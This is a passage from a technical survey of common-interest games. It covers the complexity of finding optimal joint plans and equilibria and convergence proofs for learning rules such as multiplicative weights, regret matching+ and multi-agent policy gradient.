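Independence does change the route to the best outcome. A coordinator starting from "always BB" can move probability directly to AA, and the payoff rises steadily from 1 to 2. Independent players can't do this, and if both raise their probability of A at the same rate, the payoff falls from 1 to 2/3 before rising to 2. Every other gradual route also dips to 2/3 or lower, because the points with a payoff above 2/3 form two separate regions, one around each pure equilibrium. A method that only ever improves the payoff will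 stay in the region where it starts.

### Reading the best plan off a table, or failing to

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* that when players share a payoff, a single pass through the written-out payoff table finds the largest entry, which is both the best joint plan and an equilibrium. But *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* shows that in general two-player games, even with the table in hand, it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a given amount, meaning that this is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

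The shortcut fails when the table is too large to write down. Fifty players with two options each have 2⁵⁰ joint actions, about a quadrillion. The game may still have a short description if the payoff is a sum of small pieces. In a network coordination game, the players are the nodes of a graph, and each edge is a two-player game that pays both players the same amount. With 50 players, there are at most 1,225 of these two-player games. Each player earns the total from its own edges, which makes this a potential game. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, note that paying everyone the total over all edges turns it into a common-interest game with the same equilibria.

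Now suppose each edge adds its weight to the shared payoff when its two players choose different options, and adds nothing when they choose the same one. The players' choices split them into two groups, and the total payoff is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Maximizing it is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. If bᵢ is player i's choice, written as 0 or 1, the edge between i and j contributes its weight times bᵢ + bⱼ − 2bᵢbⱼ. This formula has the same bilinear form as the payoff in the two-option game.

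The search can get stuck in a game with four players in a ring. Edges 1–2 and 3–4 have weight 2, and edges 2–3 and 4–1 have weight 3. If players 1 and 2 choose A while 3 and 4 choose B, the total is 6. Each player gets 3 from its edges and would get only 2 by switching, so this is an equilibrium. If players 1 and 3 choose A while 2 and 4 choose B, every edge joins players with different choices and the total is 10. Two players have to switch together to get from the first outcome to the second.

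In max-cut games with no negative weights, every equilibrium still achieves at least half the best total. What a player would earn from A and what it would earn from B add up to the total weight of its edges, so at any equilibrium it earns at least half of that weight. Common-interest games in general have no such guarantee. If the two-option game paid 1,000 for AA and still paid 1 for BB, both players choosing B would remain an equilibrium.

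### Private information

When players have private information, the best plan is hard to find even if there are only two players and each acts once. Chu and Halpern prove this with a game built from a logical puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true.

In the game, chance picks a clause and one of its three terms. Player 1 sees only the variable in that term and declares it true or false. Player 2 sees only the clause and names one of its terms. Both earn 3 if player 2 names the term chance picked and player 1's declaration makes it true, and nothing otherwise. Player 1's strategy is a complete assignment of truth values. Player 2 names the right term one time in three, so the pair can average at most 1, and they reach 1 only if the assignment satisfies every clause. An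 efficient way to find the best joint plan would therefore solve 3SAT, which is NP-complete. Chu and Halpern add that settling for a fixed fraction of the best payoff doesn't make the problem easier.

With 200 clauses and 50 variables, the game's tree has only 3,600 endings, but player 1 alone has 2⁵⁰ strategies. If the players had opposite interests, the linear programme over sequences of moves would solve a tree of this size efficiently, because it optimises only one player's plan at a time. The team has to choose two plans at once, and its payoff multiplies them together. So when two players hold private information and the input is a game tree, the best joint plan is no longer the easier thing to find, as it was in the opening section, but the harder one.

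The problem gets much harder when the agents act repeatedly. The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step every agent receives its own observation and chooses an action, the actions together change the state of the world, and the team receives one reward. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that deciding whether two agents can reach a given reward is NEXP-complete if the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

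This result is stronger than NP-hardness because NEXP-complete problems have been proved to lack efficient algorithms, while NP-hardness alone has not been proved to rule them out. The problem is solvable in polynomial time for a single agent that sees everything. For a single agent with a partial view, it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Adding a second agent with different observations raises the complexity to NEXP, even if the two agents' observations together always reveal the state.

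Bernstein and colleagues base their proof on a tiling puzzle, in which a solver must cover a square board so that neighbouring tiles match. Each agent receives one position on the board, bit by bit, and must then name the tile that belongs there. The two positions may be identical or adjacent, and neither agent knows the other's. The team receives a penalty if the answers are inconsistent. The agents can be sure of avoiding it only if they agree in advance on a correct tiling of the entire board. A board with 2ⁿ squares on each side takes only about n bits to describe, so the plan can be exponentially larger than the problem's description.

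*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief. A single agent can summarize everything it has seen as one probability distribution over the possible states. Two agents with different observations have different distributions, and each must also allow for what the other may have seen. A channel that made all observations public would return the team to the single-agent problem, but more limited communication may not help. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, examined several restricted classes of Dec-POMDP, ranging in complexity from polynomial time to NEXP, and found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any of them.

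Adding an opposing team can make the problem even harder. In *Competition adds complexity* (2007), Goldsmith and Mundhenk asked whether one team has policies that earn a positive reward whatever an opposing team does. For teams of two or more, this problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, meaning nondeterministic exponential time plus a subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. Despite the paper's title, this does not contradict the claim that common interest is harder, because the proof requires teams on both sides. Goldsmith and Mundhenk acknowledge this and leave the contest between two single players open.

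If those two players may randomize, the methods of the previous section find the value of the game in at most exponential time. They write out the full game tree, which takes exponential time and space, and then solve a linear programme of that size. The cooperative problem is NEXP-complete, and most complexity theorists believe that such problems take longer than exponential time. On that assumption, two partners with separate observations face a harder planning problem than two opponents do. Two opposing teams face a problem at least as hard as either of these.

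### How hard it is to find any equilibrium

Finding any one equilibrium is a less demanding task. Every finite game has an equilibrium, and a computer can easily check a proposed one. Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, explain that no problem with these two properties can be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which is widely believed to be false. Theorists therefore classify such problems by the reason a solution must exist, rather than by NP-hardness.

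General games have equilibria because of a fixed-point theorem, and the corresponding complexity class is PPAD. A second class, PLS, covers discrete local search, which keeps moving to a better neighbouring solution until there is none. The search must end, but it may take exponentially many moves. Common-interest games have equilibria for both reasons, since the players can also keep raising their shared payoff until no player can improve it alone. Finding an equilibrium of these games is therefore in both PPAD and PLS.

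Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou defined a class for such problems in 2011, called CLS (continuous local search). *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that CLS equals the overlap of PPAD and PLS, and that it consists of the problems that gradient descent on a bounded domain can solve. A CLS-complete problem is therefore as hard as finding a point where gradient descent stops, for any smooth function with a short description.

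Gradient descent may need a very long time to reach such a point precisely, and theorists have reasons to doubt that any other method is always fast. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (2026) lists several cryptographic assumptions that would fail if CLS problems were easy. One is that learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that contain small random mistakes, is hard. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on this assumption.

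Babichenko and Rubinstein gave the first proof that common-interest games reach this level of difficulty. Their games have many players, and the payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only five of them. The construction starts with a function φ on a square and two teams, which choose the points x and y. Everyone receives

−‖x − y‖² + εφ(x),

where ε is small. The first term rewards the teams for matching each other, which discourages widely spread mixed strategies. If φ rises in some direction, one team gains by moving slightly that way, because the gain grows in proportion to the distance moved while the cost of mismatch grows with its square. An equilibrium must therefore sit where φ has stopped rising.

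The hard part is turning this into a game with few actions per player. Babichenko and Rubinstein let each player choose one binary digit of a coordinate, which creates another coordination problem. Moving from 7 to 8 changes the digits from 0111 to 1000, so four players have to switch at once. They may stay at 7 even when 8 is better, just as the players of the two-option game may stay at B. Babichenko and Rubinstein solve this by adding a player who can override the final digits and make the change alone.

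These games are hard because they are too large to write as a table. Ghosh and Hollender found that even symmetric two-player games with an explicit table, where swapping the players changes nothing, are hard if both players must use the same mixed strategy. This is a natural condition when the players are copies of one program. Without it, finding an equilibrium is trivial because the largest entry in the table is one, but reaching that entry often requires the players to act differently. For example, if two robots succeed only by using different doors, sending one left and the other right always works, but robots that must use the same strategy can do no better than each choosing a door at random with equal probability.

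When both players must use the same strategy, the objective changes from xᵀAy to xᵀAx, which contains squares such as x₁². The players can then no longer always reach an equilibrium by settling on a single cell of the table. Ghosh and Hollender prove that finding a symmetric equilibrium is CLS-complete, the first such result for a natural class of two-player games given by tables.

Tewolde and colleagues extended the question to other symmetries, including ones that relabel actions. In one of their examples, two players earn 12 if they both pick yellow, both pick blue or both pick green, 10 if they both pick red, and nothing if their colours differ. Players who can't tell the three better colours apart must pick each of them with equal probability. Choosing only among those three earns them an average of 4, so the best they can do is both pick red.

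Their results show that finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries is CLS-complete in common-interest games and PPAD-complete in general games. In two-player zero-sum games, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium that respects every symmetry. It searches the convex set of equilibria for the most evenly spread one, which automatically treats interchangeable actions alike. The equilibria of a common-interest game need not form a convex set.

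### Two options and pairwise interactions

These results left open whether simple network coordination games, with two players per edge and no symmetry requirement, are also hard. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, September 2026) proves that finding an exact equilibrium in these games is CLS-complete, even if every player has only two options.

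Theorists already knew that finding a pure equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete, but that alone does not make mixed equilibria hard to find. In the max-cut game, for instance, every player can choose by tossing a fair coin. Each player's neighbours are then equally likely to choose either option, so nobody gains by changing strategy, and the players have an equilibrium that takes no computation to find. A proof that finding any equilibrium is hard has to deal with such mixed equilibria as well as the pure ones.

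The proof starts from the problem of finding a KKT point of a quadratic function on a box, where every variable lies between 0 and 1. This problem was already known to be CLS-complete. The quadratic function may contain squares, which the payoff of a network coordination game cannot. The natural remedy is to replace z² with the product of two copies, z and w, chosen by different players, but the copies may take different values. For example, the function z − z² has its only KKT point at z = 1/2. With two copies it becomes z/2 + w/2 − zw, which has an equilibrium at z = 0 and w = 1, and neither value solves the original problem.

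The proof makes both kinds of equilibrium useful. Its game contains many copies of the original function and a discrete version of the same problem. In the discrete version, the box is divided into a very fine grid, and the task is to find a grid point that no single step improves. A standard construction turns this search into a local max-cut problem on binary variables. Pairs of control variables then link the two versions.

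Any equilibrium of the combined game yields an answer to the original problem, in a way that depends on the values of the controls. If some control lies strictly between 0 and 1, its slope must be zero. The game is built so that this zero slope also cancels the force pushing the matching pair of copies apart. Those copies therefore agree, and their common value is a KKT point of the original function. If every control is exactly 0 or 1, the controls encode a solution to the max-cut problem, which translates back to a grid point that no step improves. The grid is fine enough that a rounding step turns this point into an exact answer. An efficient way to find equilibria would therefore solve the original problem efficiently.

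A linear programme can find an equilibrium of the network game when every edge is a zero-sum game, but the problem is CLS-complete when every edge is a common-interest game. Mixing the two kinds of edge can make the problem harder than either kind alone. In an earlier paper on team games, Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the players form two groups, with common interests inside each group and zero-sum games between the groups.

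### Adding a teammate to a zero-sum game

The same difficulty arises in a two-player zero-sum game when one side becomes a team whose members randomize separately. Suppose two teammates each choose A or B while an opponent guesses A or B. The team earns 1 if the teammates match each other and the opponent guesses wrong, and 0 otherwise. With a shared coin that the opponent can't see, the team wins half the time. Without the coin, let p and q be the teammates' probabilities of choosing A. They win with probability pq if the opponent guesses B and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the opponent guesses A. The smaller of these probabilities is at most 1/4, reached when p = q = 1/2.

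If the opponent has to commit first, the teammates can both choose the option the opponent is less likely to guess, and they again win at least half the time. The value is therefore 1/4 or 1/2 depending on which side commits first, so the minimax theorem fails. Against an opponent, the teammates' independence lowers the best payoff they can guarantee, which it never does in a pure common-interest game. In *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2023) point out that the usual linear programme no longer finds an equilibrium, and that an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad for a team compared with coordinated play.

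Kalogiannis and colleagues proved that finding equilibria in games between two teams is CLS-hard. They also constructed games between two pairs of players in which optimistic gradient methods fail to converge to the mixed equilibrium, although these methods stop the cycling in two-player zero-sum games.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues then showed in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) that two teammates against one opponent are enough for CLS-completeness. They start from Ghosh and Hollender's symmetric games, where identical strategies are a requirement, and instead use the opponent to push the teammates towards identical strategies through their incentives. The harder problem of finding the team's best equilibrium is NP-hard.

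### Worst cases and very fine precision

These proofs concern the hardest games of a given kind, and games that engineers care about may be much easier. Sokota (2020), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, notes that even finding a nearly optimal plan for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete. Sokota's algorithm nevertheless found optimal joint plans in most runs on two common-payoff games, one a simplified form of bridge. The games had up to tens of thousands of states and hundreds of actions. A simpler method, in which the agents take turns improving their policies, always reaches a point where no agent can improve alone, but that point can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

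The CLS results also depend on requiring extreme precision. They apply when the permitted error ε is part of the input, written in binary, so that fifty extra digits can make it 2⁵⁰ times smaller. The difficulty disappears at coarser precision, because gradient ascent on a common payoff needs at most a constant times 1/ε² steps. For ε = 0.01 that bound is a manageable 10,000 times the constant, but for ε = 2⁻⁵⁰ it is 2¹⁰⁰ times the constant, which is too many steps to run. Ghosh and Hollender conclude that the symmetric equilibria they study are easy to find whenever 1/ε grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

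The same holds for a team facing a single opponent, but not for general games. Finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game remains PPAD-complete at this coarser precision, as does finding one between two teams of two. Theorists believe that PPAD is strictly larger than CLS. The difficulty of finding any equilibrium of a common-interest game therefore lies between that of two-player zero-sum games and that of general games. It exceeds that of zero-sum games only when the game is too large to write out as a table or the equilibrium must meet some extra condition. CLS-hardness matters little to an engineer who can tolerate an error of one per cent, but the NP-hardness and NEXP-hardness of finding the best plan still matter a good deal.

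Complexity results also limit what agents can learn quickly. A computer can simulate agents that learn by simple rules, so if such agents always reached an exact equilibrium quickly, simulating them would be an efficient algorithm for a CLS-complete problem. Babichenko and Rubinstein similarly argue that drivers and other self-interested agents can hardly be expected to find an equilibrium that no purpose-built algorithm can find. The complexity proofs do not rule out separate agents learning approximate equilibria quickly, but whether the agents do so depends on the rules they follow.

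## Convergence proofs: learning from one's own payoff gradient

Separate learners who don't know the payoff table can learn from the average payoff of each of their own actions against the partner's current strategy. For the first player, these averages form the vector Ay, whose entry for action i is (Ay)ᵢ = Aᵢ₁y₁ + Aᵢ₂y₂ + …. The second player receives the corresponding vector Aᵀx. Neither player needs to know the other's strategy or even how many actions the other has.

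When each learner gets its own payoff gradient as feedback, simple learning rules converge more reliably in common-interest games than in zero-sum games. The proofs cover whether separate learners eventually reach an equilibrium, but they mostly don't cover how good that equilibrium is.

### One function to climb

The vector Ay is the first player's part of the gradient of the shared payoff xᵀAy, and Aᵀx is the second player's part. If xᵢ rises by a small amount, the payoff changes by that amount times (Ay)ᵢ. Each player sees only its own part, but when both follow their parts, they jointly perform gradient ascent on the shared payoff.

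In the two-option game, the payoff 3pq − p − q + 1 has slope 3q − 1 for the first player and 3p − 1 for the second. If each player changes its probability of A at a rate equal to its own slope, the shared payoff changes at the rate

(3q − 1)² + (3p − 1)²,

which is never negative. In a zero-sum game the players instead receive Ay and −Aᵀx, as *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) writes them. The second player's slope changes sign, and the first player's payoff changes at the rate (3q − 1)² − (3p − 1)². When p and q are both 1/2, the two terms cancel. Both strategies keep moving, but the payoff momentarily stands still.

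In the zero-sum game, no single function has the two players' slopes as its gradient. For any smooth function of p and q, the slope in p must change with q at the same rate as the slope in q changes with p. These rates are both 3 in the common-interest game, but 3 and −3 in the zero-sum game.

### Staying inside the simplex

An ordinary gradient step adds a multiple of Ay to x, and the result is generally not a probability distribution. Suppose both players of the two-option game choose option A with probability 0.05. Then x = (0.05, 0.95) and Ay = (0.1, 0.95), so a step of size 1 gives (0.15, 1.9), which adds up to 2.05 rather than 1.

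Projection repairs this by moving to the nearest point of the simplex. It subtracts the same number from every entry and replaces any negative result with 0, choosing the number so that the remaining entries add up to 1. Here it gives (0, 1), so the player drops A. If the step size is small enough, projected steps never lower the shared payoff, and each round in which some player could still gain more than ε by switching raises it by at least a constant times ε². The payoff is bounded, so there are at most a constant times 1/ε² such rounds.

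The other remedy is to multiply each probability, instead of adding to it, by a positive factor that grows with the action's payoff, and then divide by the total. The result is always a probability distribution, so no separate projection step is needed, as Panageas, Piliouras and Wang (2018) note in *Multiplicative Weights Update as a Distributed Constrained Optimization Algorithm*.

The table gives the main rules for the first player, with η as the step size. The second player's rules have the same form, with Aᵀx in place of Ay.

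| Rule | Update for action i |
|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy) |
| Baum–Eagon | xᵢ ← xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ / xᵀAy |
| Linear multiplicative weights | xᵢ ← xᵢ(1 + η(Ay)ᵢ) / (1 + η xᵀAy) |
| Exponential multiplicative weights (Hedge) | xᵢ ← xᵢ exp(η(Ay)ᵢ) / Σₖ xₖ exp(η(Ay)ₖ) |
| Regret matching+ | rᵢ ← max(0, rᵢ + (Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy), then xᵢ ← rᵢ / Σₖ rₖ |

All of them compare an action's payoff with the player's current average, xᵀAy. Under replicator dynamics, the shared payoff rises at a rate equal to the variance of the first player's action payoffs, weighted by x, plus the variance of the second player's, weighted by y. It stops rising only when, for each player, all the actions still in use earn the same payoff.

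The Baum–Eagon update makes the comparison in discrete steps and requires non-negative payoffs with a positive average. Linear multiplicative weights is the same update after adding 1/η to every entry of the payoff table. The added constant doesn't change the players' incentives, but it brings the ratios between payoffs closer to 1, so the players take smaller steps.

Under a multiplicative rule, an action with probability zero stays at zero. If one player of the two-option game always chooses A and the other always chooses B, linear multiplicative weights never changes their choices, and both earn nothing. The convergence theorems therefore require every action to start with a positive probability.

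### Why the shared payoff never falls

Under the Baum–Eagon update, two players who update at the same time can't undo each other's progress, even though each responds to a strategy that the other is about to change. Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon published the general inequality behind this result in 1967, and the two-player case has a short proof.

Let u be the current payoff xᵀAy, and let wᵢⱼ = xᵢAᵢⱼyⱼ/u be the share of it that comes from the cell in row i and column j. These shares add up to 1. If x′, y′ and u′ are the strategies and the payoff after the update, then

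u′/u = Σ wᵢⱼ (x′ᵢ/xᵢ)(y′ⱼ/yⱼ).

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms. Therefore

ln(u′/u) ≥ Σ wᵢⱼ ln(x′ᵢ/xᵢ) + Σ wᵢⱼ ln(y′ⱼ/yⱼ).

The shares in row i add up to xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ/u, which is exactly the new probability x′ᵢ. In other words, the update gives each action a probability equal to its share of the current payoff. The shares in column j likewise add up to y′ⱼ, so

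ln(u′/u) ≥ Σ x′ᵢ ln(x′ᵢ/xᵢ) + Σ y′ⱼ ln(y′ⱼ/yⱼ).

Each sum on the right is the relative entropy between a player's new and old strategies. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the strategy hasn't changed. The shared payoff therefore rises in every round in which any player changes strategy.

The proof also covers linear multiplicative weights when both players use the same η, because that rule is the Baum–Eagon update on a shifted table. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) extended the result to any number of players, each with their own constant step size, in every congestion game (congestion games are equivalent to potential games). The steps can be large as long as every multiplying factor stays positive. They found the proof by noticing that the rule belongs to the same family as the Baum–Welch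 algorithm, which statisticians use to fit hidden Markov models.

Since the payoff keeps rising but has a maximum, the players must approach points where the update changes nothing. If these points are isolated from one another and every action starts with positive probability, play converges to a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, some action unused at the limit would earn a higher payoff than average near it, so its probability would be growing there and could not fall to zero.

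Lin and colleagues extended the Baum–Eagon update to quantum common-interest games. A strategy in these games is a density matrix, which describes the state of a quantum system. Ordinary mixed strategies are the special case of a diagonal matrix. The shared payoff again rises until play reaches a fixed point. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular fraction of the optimum, so the 97% average in their experiments reflects the problems they tried. In quantum zero-sum games, by contrast, earlier work had shown that the exponential form of replicator dynamics keeps returning close to where it started.

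### Six steps in the two-option game

A small difference in starting point can send the players to different equilibria. If both use the Baum–Eagon update and start with the same probability p of choosing A, their next probability is 2p²/(2p² + (1 − p)²). The table shows two pairs of players over three rounds.

| Round | Probability of A, starting at 0.3 | Payoff | Probability of A, starting at 0.4 | Payoff |
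|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.400 | 0.680 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.679 | 0.471 | 0.723 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.710 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.794 | 0.833 | 1.416 |

The payoff rises in every round for both pairs, as the inequality requires, but the pair that starts at 0.3 converges to a payoff of 1 and the pair that starts at 0.4 converges to a payoff of 2. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these two outcomes.

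Play converges quickly because each round squares twice the odds of choosing A. If the odds are r = p/(1 − p), one round turns r into 2r², and so turns 2r into (2r)². The quantity 2r starts at 6/7 for the first pair and 4/3 for the second, so repeated squaring quickly drives it to zero for the first pair and to infinity for the second. It stays constant only if it equals 1, which happens when p is 1/3, the mixed equilibrium.

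### Avoiding saddle points

Learning can stop at the mixed equilibrium, which pays 2/3, so a convergence theorem alone doesn't exclude it. But the players almost never end up there. Suppose they use linear multiplicative weights with η = 0.1 and start very close to it. If both players' probabilities of choosing A are above 1/3 by the same small amount, the deviation grows by 6.25% per round. If one is above 1/3 and the other is equally far below, the deviation shrinks by 6.25% per round. To reach the mixed equilibrium, the players would have to start with deviations that cancel precisely. These starting points form a curve, which has no area, so a randomly chosen start misses it with probability one.

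Panageas and colleagues proved this for general objectives on a product of simplices, provided the step sizes are small and fixed. Small steps make the update reversible, so it can't map a whole region of starting points onto the curve. If the stationary points are also isolated and the objective is a ratio of polynomials, as every expected payoff is, then the learners converge to a second-order stationary point with probability one. At such a point, no shift of probability among the actions in use makes the payoff curve upwards.

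Every pure equilibrium satisfies this condition automatically, because a player who uses only one action has no other action in use to shift probability to or from. In the two-option game, avoiding saddles rules out the equilibrium with a payoff of 2/3 but leaves those with payoffs of 1 and 2. Convergence is also not guaranteed to be fast. Panageas and colleagues argue that no method is likely to find second-order points quickly in general, because such a method would also find pure equilibria of certain congestion games, which is a PLS-complete problem.

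Players can escape the worse equilibrium if they keep making occasional mistakes. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player revises at a time and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where the temperature τ controls how often players make mistakes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* notes that at low temperature this rule selects the outcome with the highest potential, which in a common-interest game is the best joint action. In the long run, the probability of each outcome is proportional to exp(shared payoff/τ). At τ = 0.2, the players in the two-option game both choose A more than 99% of the time.

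The drawback is that the players can take a long time to reach the best outcome. If both start at B, one has to choose A by mistake and earn nothing, and then the other has to revise before the first switches back. This takes about 300 revisions on average at τ = 0.2 and about 44,000 at τ = 0.1. At lower temperatures, the players spend more of their time at the best outcome once they reach it, but they take much longer to get there.

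### Steps that are too large

The guarantee that the payoff never falls depends on seemingly minor details of the update rule. The linear and exponential versions of multiplicative weights are almost the same when the step size η is small, and both keep regret low if η shrinks over time. Palaiopanos and colleagues showed that with large constant steps, the linear rule still converges but the exponential rule may not.

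Their first example has two players who each choose one of two bins. Each player's cost is 1/2 if they choose different bins and 1 if they choose the same one. Since their costs are always equal, this is a common-interest game, with the same structure as the two robots that have to use different doors. Suppose both players start with the same strategy and use the exponential rule with η = 10. If both lean towards the first bin, both find it crowded and shift sharply towards the second, then find that one crowded and shift back. For almost every shared starting strategy, each player's probability of choosing the first bin ends up alternating between 0.145 and 0.855. They then collide about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if each tossed a fair coin.

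In a second example, where one bin carries a higher penalty than the other and the step size is even larger, Palaiopanos and colleagues found a cycle that repeats every three rounds. Li and Yorke proved that a three-round cycle in a system with one variable implies cycles of every other length and uncountably many starting points from which play never settles into any cycle. The linear rule converges in both examples.

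These failures occur only if the players start with identical strategies. Let p and q be the players' probabilities of choosing the first bin in the first example. If p is slightly larger than q, each round widens the gap between the players' log-odds by 10(p − q), until one player settles in the first bin and the other in the second, which is the best outcome. Exact copies of one program start with p = q, and nothing ever makes their strategies differ, so even the linear rule can only bring them to the coin toss.

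Taking turns or using smaller steps also restores steady progress. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that a family of rules, including the exponential one, never lowers the potential when players take turns, whatever the step size η. If players update simultaneously, the same holds as long as η is at most 1/L, where L measures how fast the gradient can change. Even then, the potential may rise extremely slowly.

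### Regret matching+

Regret matching+ has no step size to choose. Each player keeps a score for every action. After each round, the player adds to each score that action's payoff minus the player's average payoff in that round, then resets any negative score to zero. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its score. Poker programs used this rule to find equilibria of very large zero-sum games, but until recently nobody knew whether it would converge in common-interest games.

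The rule can move abruptly. In the two-option game, players who start at 0.3 with scores of zero switch to B with certainty after one round, and players who start at 0.4 switch to A. In the game with two equally expensive bins, if both players start by choosing the first bin with probability 0.4, that probability jumps to 1, then 0.11, then 0.47, and then settles towards 1/2. The early overshooting leaves both players with large scores, and each new round then changes the proportions of those scores only slightly, so the rule in effect takes smaller steps after it overshoots.

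Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, proved that regret matching+ reaches an ε-KKT point in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴. The argument is simplest when the players take turns and a player updates only if it could gain more than ε. Each update then raises the shared payoff by at least

(possible gain)² / (sum of the player's scores).

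After T rounds, the sum of the scores is at most m√T, where m is the number of actions. If at least one player could still gain more than ε in every round, the payoff would have risen by at least ε²√T/m in total. That rise can't exceed the range of the payoff, so T is at most about (m × range)²/ε⁴.

When players update simultaneously, the 1/ε⁴ bound generally requires the scores to start at a suitable positive level. If they start at zero, as they usually do in practice, the proven bound is 1/ε⁸. If players take turns and old scores fade by a fixed percentage each round, the bound improves to 1/ε². For two players with two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01, the bound with turn-taking is about 400 million rounds without fading and about 200,000 when scores fade by 1% per round.

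Regret matching+ appears to perform much better in practice than these worst-case figures. Anagnostides and colleagues took up the question partly because Tewolde and co-authors had found that it clearly outperformed gradient descent on a set of benchmark problems. Resetting negative scores to zero is essential, since plain regret matching, which lets scores stay negative, can take exponentially long even in a two-player common-interest game.

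### When players see only their rewards

Most real agents don't observe the whole vector Ay, only the reward for the action they chose. An agent can still estimate the vector by dividing each reward by the probability of the action that produced it. If it chooses an action one time in ten, it credits that action with ten times the reward on those occasions and with zero otherwise, so the estimate is right on average. The estimate becomes very noisy when the probability is small, so the agent has to keep trying every action now and then.

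*Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) proves convergence with even less information. Players choose from a continuous range of strategies and receive only noisy feedback about which of two nearby strategies is better for them. In games with an ordinal potential, a player who improves their own outcome by changing strategy also raises the potential, though not necessarily by the same amount. The feedback therefore indicates which strategy gives the higher potential, even though no player observes the potential itself. Under certain smoothness conditions, play converges to the set of Nash equilibria with probability one.

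In zero-sum games, players who see only their rewards can also approach equilibrium, but researchers had to design special rules to make the players' current strategies converge, rather than only their averages. According to *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026), the first high-probability result of this kind for payoff tables came in 2023. Its error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds. The 2026 rule improves the rate to T^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many.

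### Policy gradient in games with states

Agents in reinforcement learning usually act in a world that their actions change. A policy tells an agent how to act in each state, and its value is the expected sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor of γ per time step. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) defined a Markov potential game as one where a single function changes by the same amount as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Games in which all agents always receive the same reward are a special case.

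The immediate rewards in each state don't determine whether the whole game has a potential. In one example, the first agent earns 2 in one state and the second agent earns 2 in the other, whatever they do there, so neither state contains any conflict. But the agents stay in the same state if their choices match and move if they differ. In each state, the agent who earns there therefore wants to match and the other wants to mismatch, which makes the whole game a contest with no equilibrium in deterministic policies. In another example, the agents have opposite interests in one state, but in the next state each receives the reward that the other has just earned. Over time they share all the rewards, and the game has a potential.

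Leonardos and colleagues proved that if every agent separately follows the projected gradient of its own value, the group reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². Each agent's gradient is its part of the gradient of the potential, and projecting each policy separately gives the same result as projecting them all together, so the agents are jointly performing gradient ascent on the potential. Near a point where this ascent stops, each agent faces a single-agent problem with the others' policies fixed. Such problems have no poor stopping points, provided the starting states give the agent enough coverage of the states that matter, so each agent is close to its best reply.

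The bound grows with the number of agents times the number of actions per agent, not with the number of joint actions. For ten agents with five actions each, that means a factor of 50 instead of nearly ten million. The dependence on the discount factor γ is much worse, since the bound contains 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is ten billion for γ = 0.99. If the agents have to estimate their gradients from experience, the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/ε⁶. Leonardos and colleagues also stress that the agents may not reach the best equilibrium, because different equilibria can have different values. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) continues this work for games with only an approximate potential.

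### One rule for both kinds of game

A direct comparison requires the same learning rule in both settings. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) provides such a rule. The agents observe the current state and their own rewards, but not the other agents' actions or the rules that govern the world.

Each agent has three components that learn at different speeds. A fast critic estimates the value of each of the agent's own actions in each state, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the next state. An actor holds the agent's strategy and gradually shifts it towards the action with the highest estimated value, while still choosing at random a small fraction of the time. A slow critic updates the long-run value of each state. Because the speeds differ, the strategy barely changes while the fast critic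 updates its estimates, and the state values barely change while the actor adjusts the strategy. The agents are therefore in effect playing an ordinary game in each state.

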